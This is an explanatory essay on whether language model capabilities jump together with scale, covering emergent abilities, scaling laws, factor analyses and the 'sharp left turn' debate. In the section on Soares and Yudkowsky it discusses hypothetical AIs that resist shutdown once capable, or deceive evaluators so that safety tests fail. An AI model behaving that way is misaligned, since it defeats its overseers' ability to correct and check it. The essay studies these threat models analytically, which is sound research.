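# Do language model capabilities jump together as models scale?

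## Scaling, benchmarks and emergent abilities

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, and their average accuracy at predicting text has risen smoothly as they grew. Performance on particular tasks improves less smoothly. On three-digit addition, for instance, models across a wide range of sizes fail almost every time, and then a much larger one gets most sums right. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Whether many of them appear at the same point is a separate question from whether any one appears suddenly, and it bears on an argument in AI safety about systems that become competent at many things at once.

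### Training, loss and scale

Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a passage, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more likely. Each training step is one such adjustment, based on a large batch of passages.

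Each training run starts from random parameter values determined by its seed. Two runs with the same data, model size and settings but different seeds can produce somewhat different models. During a run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which researchers can test to see what the model could do at each point in training.

Pre-training loss is the average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3.0; at 14% it is about 2.0, and at 100% it is zero. Researchers usually report the average over text the model did not see in training.

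"Scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data in tokens, or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates compute at about six operations per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and about four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by this estimate its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

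Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss falls as a power law in each of the three quantities, provided that neither of the other two is in short supply. For the number of parameters *N* they fitted

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

where *N_c* is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. A tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%, and a tenfold increase in well-spent compute by about 11%. So the returns are steady but small, and a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes shows a straight line. The line cannot continue for ever, because no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore writes the law with a floor,

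$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

in which *C* is the chosen measure of scale and only the part of the loss above the floor *L∞* shrinks.

The regularity has held up well. Brown and colleagues extended the compute trend by two orders of magnitude and saw at most a slight departure from it. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which uses ordinary next-token models as its baseline, reports approximate power laws over the compute budgets it covers.

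### Scores on single tasks

Most people want a model to translate, answer questions or write code, not just to reach a low loss, and researchers measure these abilities with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A model that has only been pre-trained can attempt one because almost any task can be written as text to complete. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The Swahili translation of" some phrase "is" and then stops. In few-shot prompting, the researcher puts solved examples before the new item, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments, without changing the model's parameters.

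The scoring rule determines what score a model gets when it cannot do the task. For example, MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, is multiple-choice with four options, so guessing scores 25%. On a task that requires the exact answer, guessing scores close to zero.

Combined scores on many tasks tend to improve as loss falls, but the score on any one task may not. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain that a single task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. For example, arithmetic makes up very little of ordinary text, so a model that suddenly masters it will barely change its average loss. They compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

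Scores on most tasks rise fairly smoothly as models grow, and only a minority jump abruptly. Brown and colleagues compared eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found relatively smooth improvement with size on most of the tasks they tested. Scores on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, climbed steadily, and scores on unscrambling words mostly did too.

### Emergent abilities

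Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In their description, performance stays near random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call this the most widely used definition in the academic literature but find no consensus on what the term should mean. Some writers use "emergent" for anything a model picks up implicitly in pre-training, and others require evidence of a reorganisation inside the network. Here the term follows Wei and colleagues' definition.

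Three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family is the standard example. Brown and colleagues asked each model the same 2,000 random sums in plain English and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. According to Ganguli and colleagues' summary of the results, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion-parameter model 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. The models probably hadn't memorised the answers, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 sums. The largest model's mistakes also included failing to carry a one, as you would expect if it were calculating imperfectly.

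Even in this clean case, the scale at which the ability "appears" depends on the threshold chosen for success. Wei and colleagues place it at 13 billion parameters, or 2.3 × 10²² operations, where the score first clearly leaves the floor. Requiring half the sums to be right would place it at 175 billion. The family has no model between those two sizes, so the data cannot show whether the score jumped at 20 billion parameters or climbed gradually across the thirteenfold gap. An onset, the point at which the score on a task first passes a threshold of success, is therefore only as precise as the spacing of the models, and it means little unless the threshold is stated.

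The definition also combines the claim that the gain is sharp with the claim that the model size at which it appears is hard to predict from smaller models. Either can be true without the other. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, while a slow improvement may begin at a model size that nobody foresaw.

The sharpness claim depends partly on how answers are scored. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that in arithmetic the loss on the correct answer improves smoothly with the number of parameters, which an all-or-nothing score can hide. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, illustrates the claim about prediction. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single solved example. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and they proposed an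 architectural change. According to Wei and colleagues, that change proved unnecessary, because PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance without it.

Whether abilities jump together depends on how sharply each one improves and at what scale, not on whether researchers predicted the improvement. Ten abilities could all surprise researchers and still appear at ten different scales, or they could all appear at a single scale that someone had correctly forecast.

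### From one sharp gain to many

The sharp left turn is a hypothesised point at which an AI's capabilities start to generalise across many domains but its alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intend) does not. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines it similarly. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares expects it to happen when systems begin to work really well in domains far beyond their training, including ones that allow them to reshape the world.

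One version of this scenario requires the capabilities to appear both abruptly and together. As language models grow or train for longer, do abrupt gains on many tasks occur at the same point, or one by one?

A long list of emergent abilities does not settle whether capabilities jump together, because each ability could emerge at a different scale. Wei and Tay (2022), in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, note that the scale of emergence can differ between tasks and between models. Brown and colleagues averaged scores across 42 benchmarks and found that the combined score rose steadily with model size when models received only an instruction and no solved examples. This would be unlikely if most of the 42 tasks had jumped at once, but a few abrupt jumps could have coincided without much effect on the total, since most of the tasks improve gradually. Brown and colleagues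 also warn against treating the pooled score as a rigorous measure. Testing whether capabilities jump together therefore requires comparing the onsets of separate tasks directly, which in turn requires some way of ordering models.

### Three ways of lining up models

Researchers can compare finished models by size or training compute. Both measures rank the GPT-3 models in the same order, because every model trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The rankings may differ across families. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Gopher has 280 billion, yet training each took about 5 × 10²³ operations. An ability that shows up in both therefore appears at about the same compute but at parameter counts that differ fourfold. Wei and colleagues caution that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data may lower it. Such comparisons also rarely include many models,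 and each model comes from a separate training run with its own seed.

Checkpoints allow a much finer comparison, by step within one training run. *Pythia* (2023) presents a suite of models made for this purpose. Its developers saved checkpoints throughout training and gave every model its data in the same order, so a small and a large model can be compared after training on exactly the same text. The suite runs from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with 144 intermediate checkpoints per model, according to *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024). That paper tested 18 checkpoints between step 0 and step 143,000. They are concentrated near the start, and the last three are more than 40,000 steps apart, so gains late in training would still be hard to tell apart.

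An ability can jump during training without jumping across model sizes, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose every model in a family learns to copy a phrase from earlier in a passage at around step 1,000. Each model's checkpoints would show a jump, but a comparison of the finished models would not, because all of them would have learned to copy by then. Now suppose only the largest model ever learns to add. A comparison by size would show a jump at the top, but none of the smaller models' checkpoints would show the ability.

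Training steps and checkpoints are also hard to compare directly. The smallest GPT-3 model processed about half a million tokens per step and the largest 3.2 million, so training on the same 300 billion tokens took them roughly 600,000 and 94,000 steps respectively. The same step number therefore corresponds to different amounts of text. Researchers also commonly make smaller updates to a model's weights towards the end of a run, as Kaplan and colleagues did, so a checkpoint from halfway through is not equivalent to a model whose whole training used half as much text. Pre-training loss partly solves these problems, because researchers can measure it on both a half-trained large model and a finished small one, then check whether a given ability appears at the same loss in both.

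The remaining option is to compare models by release date. This comparison is the closest to what people worry about, because it covers the most capable systems, but it is also the least controlled, because successive models can differ in size, data and method all at once. Berti and colleagues describe a newer class of reasoning models whose developers add reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, after pre-training and let the model search for an answer when it is asked a question. If scores in mathematics and coding both jump between two releases, the reason may be a new round of reinforcement learning on those subjects, and the jump would not show what happens when only parameters or pre-training compute increase.

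## What the sharp left turn needs from the timing of capability gains

Nate Soares introduced the sharp left turn in June 2022 mainly to explain why alignment would fail, and he said little about timing. His argument requires an AI to become competent in many domains. Other writers have since proposed versions that differ on whether this happens in every domain at once and whether it happens abruptly. Only some of these versions imply that test scores would jump together.

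### Soares's argument

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that some team will eventually build an AI that can master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most impressive feats, much as humans reached the Moon without having been selected for skill at rocket engineering.

He expects this because a system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from many different training tasks. He compares these lessons to the few simple laws of arithmetic that underlie countless facts about adding and sharing out apples. Someone who has grasped those laws can apply them to money or bricks too. On this view, good thinking is an attractor, because training tends to push the system towards it whatever tasks the developers choose, and a system that gets close enough becomes good at tasks nobody trained it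 on.

A good method for working out what is true and what would work can serve almost any goal, so varied training does not push an AI towards its developers' goals in the same way. Soares therefore expects competence to carry over to new situations while good behaviour breaks down. For example, developers might use a range of video games to train an AI to let certain characters remove it from the game. He expects that training to fail once the AI is capable enough to see that being switched off would stop it achieving its goals.

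His precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but when humans came to understand this, they did not adopt it as their aim, and even invented condoms. Humans also far outperform other animals on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, because they build machines. A graph of the best performance by any species on each measure would show a sharp kink when humans arrived.

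These kinks coincide only on a very coarse timescale. Thousands of years before anyone flew, ships carried more cargo than any animal could. Both gains would appear at the same point on a graph covering 500 million years, but far apart on one covering the last 5,000 years. Wide gaps between model sizes can likewise make separate gains look simultaneous.

Soares has in mind intelligence that is "general enough to be dangerous", which humans have and chimpanzees don't. He says in a footnote that he does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. He accepts that this could cause a sharp left turn, but points out that humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

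Soares also says in advance that a model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions would be little evidence either way, because he expects AIs to improve on tests of alignment before the turn. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. So could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a turn, but he does not specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them. This makes his version hard to test. If researchers showed that language models acquire skills one at a time, he could reply that no model had yet reached the relevant level. He concedes that people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this an inconvenient property of his model.

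### Breadth, timing and abruptness

Two months later, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues published a breakdown of the scenario on the Alignment Forum. Claim 1 is that an AI's capabilities will generalise far, meaning it will perform well in many domains its training did not target. Sub-claim 1a is that capabilities in different domains will all generalise at the same time, and sub-claim 1b is that this will happen in a discrete transition, not continuously. Claim 2 is that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and claim 3 is that humans will be unable to prevent it or correct the AI in time.

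Krakovna and colleagues mark claims 1a and 1b as optional. Either would make the scenario more dangerous, but it can happen without them. An AI that became expert at hacking one year and at bioengineering the next could still end up with both skills and goals its developers never intended. One of the group later commented that a more widely shared account of AI risk includes claims 1 and 3 but neither optional claim.

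The two sub-claims are also independent of each other, and a joint jump requires both. Suppose scores in mathematics, coding and persuasion all climb steadily from 20% to 80% as training compute grows a thousandfold. That fits claim 1a but not 1b. If the scores instead jump from 20% to 80% at different levels of compute, each domain has its own abrupt transition, but 1a is false.

In support of claim 1a, Krakovna and colleagues cite item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. They summarise the item as the claim that capability gains from intelligence are highly correlated. Yudkowsky instead warns that fast capability gains "may break lots of previous alignment-required invariants simultaneously". An alignment-required invariant is a regularity that holds during training and that good behaviour depends on. For early humans, one such regularity was that sex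 often led to children. A desire for sex was therefore enough to produce descendants until contraception broke the link.

Item 15 is about alignment failures that coincide. In it, Yudkowsky calls fast capability gains likely, but he does not argue that gains in different domains will occur together. His example only partly supports that idea. He describes a human "takeoff" lasting about 50,000 years, in which farming arrived after some 40,000 years without immediately breaking humans' alignment with reproductive fitness. That alignment broke later, with a burst of technology that included contraception. Many capabilities therefore arrived close together on an evolutionary timescale, which may be why Krakovna and colleagues read the item as they did.

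Alignment failures can coincide even if capability gains don't. An AI that learned to deceive its evaluators could invalidate every safety test that relies on its answers, without getting any better at chemistry or translation. Benchmark evidence that capabilities jump at different times would therefore not count against item 15.

Item 22 is better support for claim 1a. Yudkowsky argues there that general intelligence exists, rather than just many unrelated special-purpose solutions, because of a relatively simple core structure. If he is right, an AI that acquires this core should improve in many domains. But he does not say how abruptly training would produce it, or how soon each domain would improve.

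### Three premises behind a joint jump

The argument for a joint jump requires that a core of general intelligence exists, serves all domains, and arises abruptly in training. The first two conditions support claim 1a, and the third adds claim 1b. There are serious objections to all three.

Yudkowsky believes in a core because he thinks questions about how the world works have something like a single answer. A system with wrong beliefs makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the errors. This correction favours similar methods of forming beliefs and choosing actions, whatever the subject. The main evidence that such methods exist is that human brains, which evolved among hunter-gatherers, can also do physics and engineering.

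Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that cultural transmission explains the human leap. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genome once. Even if people passed on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than evolution. If Pope is right, human brains could have improved gradually and still produced a sudden leap once knowledge began to accumulate.

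Pope thinks AI development has no comparable bottleneck to remove. Developers already put most of their computing into one long training run, not into millions of short-lived learners whose knowledge they then delete. He also attributes the breadth of human ability to science and culture, which gave people better "training data" in more and more domains. If AI works the same way, a sudden gain in generality would require a matching expansion of its training data. This counts against capabilities jumping together because of a change in the model alone. It does not rule out a joint jump when developers scale up pre-training, since a larger body of text can add material on many subjects at once.

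Pope concludes that if we understand the cause of the human leap, and that cause does not apply to AI, then forecasts of AI progress should not appeal to evolution at all. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, calls this "quite a leap", because explaining one development in human history does not make every other comparison with evolution worthless. We also may not understand the cause. Pope's calculation shows that culture is fast, but it does not show what started it. Other animals pass on learned behaviour through imitation and parental teaching, so some transmission existed long before humans. The decisive change may have been something like symbolic language, which could have arisen fairly suddenly and improved many skills together.

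Archaeologists disagree about how sudden the change was. According to *Expanding the causal menu* (2024), for a long time the orthodox view was that modern behaviour emerged suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. *Regional patterns of diachronic technological change in the Howiesons Poort* (2020) describes several current models. Klein still favours a sudden change, but in Africa about 50,000 to 40,000 years ago, and attributes it to genetic mutations affecting the brain. McBrearty and Brooks see a gradual accumulation that began 200,000 to 150,000 years ago. Conard proposes several origins on different timescales.

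*The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* (2019) gives dates for new human behaviours that look staggered. People were mixing ochre into pigments and piercing shells for ornaments by around 100,000 years ago. Engraved plaques appear by about 80,000 years ago, there is evidence of fire-hardening by 72,000 years ago or earlier, and modern humans expanded out of Africa around 70,000 years ago. Older examples may not have survived, so the true order could be different. Change was much faster than before, when innovations were typically followed by hundreds of thousands of years of stasis. But the new behaviours were still spread over tens of thousands of years, so humans are a better precedent for a broad acceleration than for capabilities jumping together.

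Even if a core exists, its benefits may reach different domains at different times. Yudkowsky points out in item 8 that any algorithm good enough to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, but chemistry and persuasion have much less in common. One commenter on Soares's post notes that matter and energy are equivalent, yet learning to harness huge amounts of energy did not enable people to make huge amounts of matter, because even a lot of energy converts into very little matter. The commenter was asking whether AIs would start to pursue goals coherently at around the time they became superhuman scientists, but the point also applies to a pair of capabilities. A better reasoner might improve at mathematics straight away and still need years of laboratory results to improve at biology.

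Feedback also differs between domains. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, notes that software can check who won a chess game or whether a formal proof is valid, so an AI can practise both with unlimited, reliable feedback. Nothing similar exists for economics or running a business. He observes that reasoning models trained on problems with known answers got better at new science and mathematics problems, but he had heard that they got no better at poetry, or even slightly worse. The poetry report is second-hand and concerns early reasoning models, so I don't put much weight on it, but it illustrates how training could improve a skill that several subjects share without improving other skills.

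The last premise is that training reaches the core abruptly. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky use nuclear fission to argue that sudden effects are possible. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. If each one leads to 0.99 new neutrons on average, the reaction will almost certainly have died out after 1,000 rounds, but if each leads to 1.01, there will be about 21 million neutrons. A tiny change in the amount of uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows.

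They think something similar probably happened in human evolution. Our brains are three or four times larger than those of chimpanzees, but they have mostly the same parts and grew gradually as we evolved. Perhaps many abilities each had to become good enough before they could work together, and the last one to mature held back the rest. This shows how smooth progress could produce a joint jump, but not that AI training will cross such a threshold. Soares and Yudkowsky don't think their case for danger depends on one. Their wider argument requires only that AIs keep improving until they surpass humans, quickly or slowly. An abrupt transition might still give some warning, as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda suggested in 2022.

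### A turn that begins with autonomous learning

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope has explained only part of human progress. In Byrnes's view, people have to select good ideas and keep building on them, as well as pass them on quickly. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper, who would come out with more and better knowledge of mathematics. They would have done this without new data, by producing ideas, judging which ones made sense, and using those to reach further ideas.

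Byrnes places the sharp left turn at the point where AI can do this without limit in any domain. In January 2025, he judged that publicly available models could not do so to any significant degree. They could build on a new idea only within the text they could process at once, or through further training. He allowed that unreleased models might already be developing the ability. He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, possibly a couple of years. His version therefore does not need claim 1b, but it keeps something close to 1a, since he expects an advance that works in every domain from mathematics to philosophy.

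Byrnes still held in 2026 that language models lacked this kind of continual learning. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks. He predicts that it could not do original work in the subject, however many notes it wrote for itself, because its parameters would stay fixed and it would have to make sense of many unfamiliar, interlocking concepts from scratch each time it produced a token. Other participants reply that a model might write explanations suited to how it processes text, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to do so. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

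People in the field disagree about how hard continual learning is to solve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever see the lack of it as a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested the problem may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July of that year, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) still presented it as the next question for the field. This fits Byrnes's view that the turn has not begun, although a problem can remain open after some systems have partly solved it.

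If Byrnes is right about where the turn occurs, comparing finished models of different sizes would not reveal it. These comparisons normally use models whose parameters no longer change, so they measure what each model can do now, not what it could teach itself over several months. On Byrnes's account, humans 100,000 years ago were roughly as intelligent as people today, but a test of their skills at the time would not have shown that humans would later build aeroplanes. A better test would leave AI systems running without new data or training from humans and measure whether they kept improving in many domains.

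The table sets out what each version predicts for capability scores as parameters or training compute increase, and whether such scores can test it.

| Version of the claim | Prediction for capability scores | Can these scores test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalise far (claim 1) | Success in domains that training did not target, with no particular timing | Yes, for breadth |
| They generalise together but gradually (1a without 1b) | Scores in different domains rise together, without jumps | Yes, within the range of models tested |
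| They generalise abruptly but at different points (1b without 1a) | Staggered jumps | Yes, within the range of models tested |
| They generalise together and abruptly (1a and 1b) | A joint jump | Yes, within the range of models tested |
| The turn comes at an unspecified level of capability (Soares) | None below that level | No |
| Alignment-required invariants break together (Yudkowsky, item 15) | None | No, this requires tests of alignment |
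| The turn is the start of open-ended autonomous learning (Byrnes) | None for models that stop learning after training | No, this requires systems that keep learning |

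## How to tell joint jumps from staggered jumps and shared trends

If capabilities generalise both together and abruptly, then as training compute or parameter count increases, scores on many different tasks should jump at the same point. Scores can also seem to jump together for other reasons. Researchers most often report the correlation between benchmark scores, but it does little to distinguish these explanations, as a simple mathematical model shows.

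### One ability and many difficulties

Suppose a language model's overall ability is a single number, θ, and task *i* has difficulty *b_i*. The model's chance of success on that task is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b_i)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, so if 50% is also the threshold for success, each task's onset is at θ = *b_i*. The constant *a* sets the steepness, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*a* units of θ. If θ ranges over about 6 units, this rise looks like a jump when *a* = 4, because it takes only 1.1 units, but the same task seems to improve gradually when *a* = 1, because the rise takes 4.4 units.

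The equation comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate both students' abilities and the difficulty of questions from the students' answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits it to 179 language models and 38 benchmarks, giving each model one ability and each benchmark its own difficulty and steepness. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. According to the paper, steepness reflects how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are about equally hard, a model that can answer one can answer most of them, and the curve is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions gives a shallow curve, so a benchmark score can rise smoothly while accuracy on particular kinds of question jumps.

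Ho and colleagues acknowledge that giving each model a single ability is a simplification. They found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. The equation also doesn't account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

θ has no natural units. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale while flattening the curves to match. Ho and colleagues therefore anchor the scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its steepness to 1. This matters for joint jumps, because it means that θ can only leap relative to something else. A leap has to mean that θ rose unusually far for a given increase in something researchers measure separately, such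 as the logarithm of training compute.

### Leaps, bunched difficulties and missing models

In a hypothetical example, five tasks have difficulties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, all with *a* = 4, and 13 models have abilities θ that rise from 0 to 6 in steps of 0.5. Each model uses the same multiple of the previous one's compute. Every task jumps, but the jumps are staggered because their onsets are at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. No score falls as the models improve, and the average score climbs steadily from 20% at θ = 1.5 to 80% at θ = 4.5. Anyone looking only at the average would see a shared upward trend and no jumps.

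Now suppose researchers have one model with θ = 2.5 and the next has θ = 4.5. The table gives their scores and those of a model halfway between.

| Difficulty of task | Score at θ = 2.5 | Score at θ = 3.5 | Score at θ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 12% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 12% |

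Between θ = 2.5 and θ = 4.5, the tasks of difficulty 3 and 4 each gain 88 points, and the other three gain about 12 points or less. If the second model used only the usual multiple of the first one's compute, θ did jump, and the two tasks jumped together. If it used far more compute, θ may have risen at its normal rate. In that case, the tasks appear to jump together only because the researchers have no model from the range where one task had improved sharply and the other had not.

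Even a real jump in general ability raises scores on only some tasks. Tasks that were already easy leave no room to improve, and scores on tasks that are still far too hard stay near zero. Scores on a few tasks therefore can't establish or rule out a jump in general ability, even if they all jump together or all stay flat.

Tasks can also jump together while θ rises steadily, if their difficulties are close. Suppose the difficulties are 1, 3, 3, 3 and 5. As θ goes from 2.5 to 3.5, three tasks rise from 12% to 88%, while the other two move by less than a point. If the three are different enough, this is a real joint jump. But it may only reflect the choice of tasks, since three types of arithmetic problem, for instance, would probably improve sharply together in almost any model. The best check is to include tasks of many difficulties. A sudden rise in θ should also improve tasks somewhat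 easier and somewhat harder than the ones that jumped, including tasks on other subjects, whereas if the difficulties are merely close, the other tasks will keep improving at their usual pace.

An apparent joint jump may be an artifact of wide gaps between the models tested, and ruling this out requires more models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that with only five models spread across many orders of magnitude of scale, a smooth but rapid sigmoid can look like a discontinuity. Such sparse spacing can also make separate jumps look simultaneous. Suppose ten tasks take off independently at random points along a range covered by five evenly spaced models. The probability that at least half of the onsets fall in the same one of the four gaps between models is about 31%. With 21 models, it is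 about 0.1%. A cluster of five onsets would therefore be unremarkable with five models, but with 21 it would be strong evidence that the tasks jumped jointly or were similarly difficult.

### Correlations of scores, gains and onsets

When researchers say that two capabilities are correlated, they usually mean that models that score higher on one task tend to score higher on the other, which is a correlation of levels. In the example of the 13 steadily improving models, scores on the tasks of difficulty 3 and 4 have a correlation of about 0.85, even though the jumps are completely separate. The rank correlation is perfect, since a more able model does better on every task.

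The levels of real benchmark scores are also highly correlated. *Benchmark correlations*, an analysis by Epoch AI (a research institute that tracks AI progress), gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that such figures depend heavily on the range of models. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover both will rank models similarly. If all the models came out within a few months of each other, the rankings would be more likely to differ.

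Statisticians can remove some of this shared trend. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), the programming test HumanEval, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each benchmark he fitted a straight line to scores by release date, then looked at how far each model was above or below the line. Before this adjustment, a single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation between models. Afterwards it accounted for 77%, and the correlations between benchmarks still averaged 0.71. (He compares this with 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks.)

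So the tendency of later models to be better does not explain most of the correlation. But the adjusted scores still measure each model's level of performance, not how abruptly performance changes with scale. Two models released on the same day may have used very different amounts of compute, and the one that used more will probably score above the trend on all five benchmarks. This would produce a strong correlation whether scores on the benchmarks had jumped together, separately or not at all.

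Correlating gains is more informative. Researchers can order models by compute, calculate how much the score on each task improves from one model to the next, and subtract the improvement expected from the usual trend. They can then check whether unusually large gains on different tasks occur at the same step. In the example, each task gains about 100 points over the whole series, but at different steps. The correlation between gains on the tasks of difficulty 3 and 4 is about 0.03. If θ instead jumps from 2.5 to 4.5 in one step, the correlation is close to 1.

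When two successive models differ widely in compute, several tasks gain a lot at once. Adjusting for the extra compute only partly corrects for this, because tasks that began improving at different scales still do so between the same two models. A model that handles the test format poorly will also score low on many tasks, so the next model will seem to have made a large joint gain. Researchers should therefore check that the gains persist and that intermediate models show them at the same scale.

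Comparing onsets is the most direct test. Within one series of models, researchers can find where each task passes a stated threshold and test whether the onsets are closer together than chance would explain. With several series, they can also test whether onsets are correlated, so that when one task takes off early in a particular model family or training run, another does too. A correlation would suggest a common cause, but it would not by itself show a joint jump, because two onsets can move together and stay far apart. For example, if a second family of models trained more efficiently, so that θ was 0.5 higher at every level of compute, all five tasks in the example would take off earlier by the same amount, and the gaps between them would stay the same.

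### Factor analyses of language models

Much of the evidence for a general ability in language models comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could explain the correlations between many scores. A task that closely follows a factor has a high loading on it. Psychologists have used factor analysis since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that people differ in a single general intelligence. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then repeats this on the remaining variation. The studies below all start from score levels.

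Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of benchmarks. The correlation between tasks averaged 0.56, and three factors fitted the data best. Reading comprehension explained 33% of the variance, text prediction 31%, and reasoning, including mathematics, 17%. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with text prediction, but reasoning and text prediction correlated at only 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero. All three factors rose with the number of parameters, comprehension most strongly. Even the three-factor model did not fit well statistically, as Burnell and colleagues expected with only 29 models, but a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave much the same three factors.

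In other studies, one general factor explains most of the variance. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a narrower one, both of which rose with parameter count, though with diminishing returns. According to Krakauer, their general factor accounted for around 66% of the variance across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, and that every benchmark had a loading above 0.76.

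The number of factors a study finds depends heavily on which models and tasks it includes. Burnell and colleagues included several tasks that directly measured how well a model predicts text, and they tested models with and without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). The instruction-tuned models reasoned better but predicted text worse, which separated these abilities in the data. A study that covered only tuned models, or left out the prediction tasks, might have found no separate factor for text prediction. The *ADELE technical blog* also interprets the conflicting results as a sign that existing test sets do not meet the conditions for discovering the structure of AI capabilities.

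Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which they call skills. These include general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They used principal axis factoring, which analyses only the variation that tasks share, whereas principal component analysis also includes variation specific to one task. They kept factors that explained more variance than a single task would, and aimed to cover 85% of the total variance.

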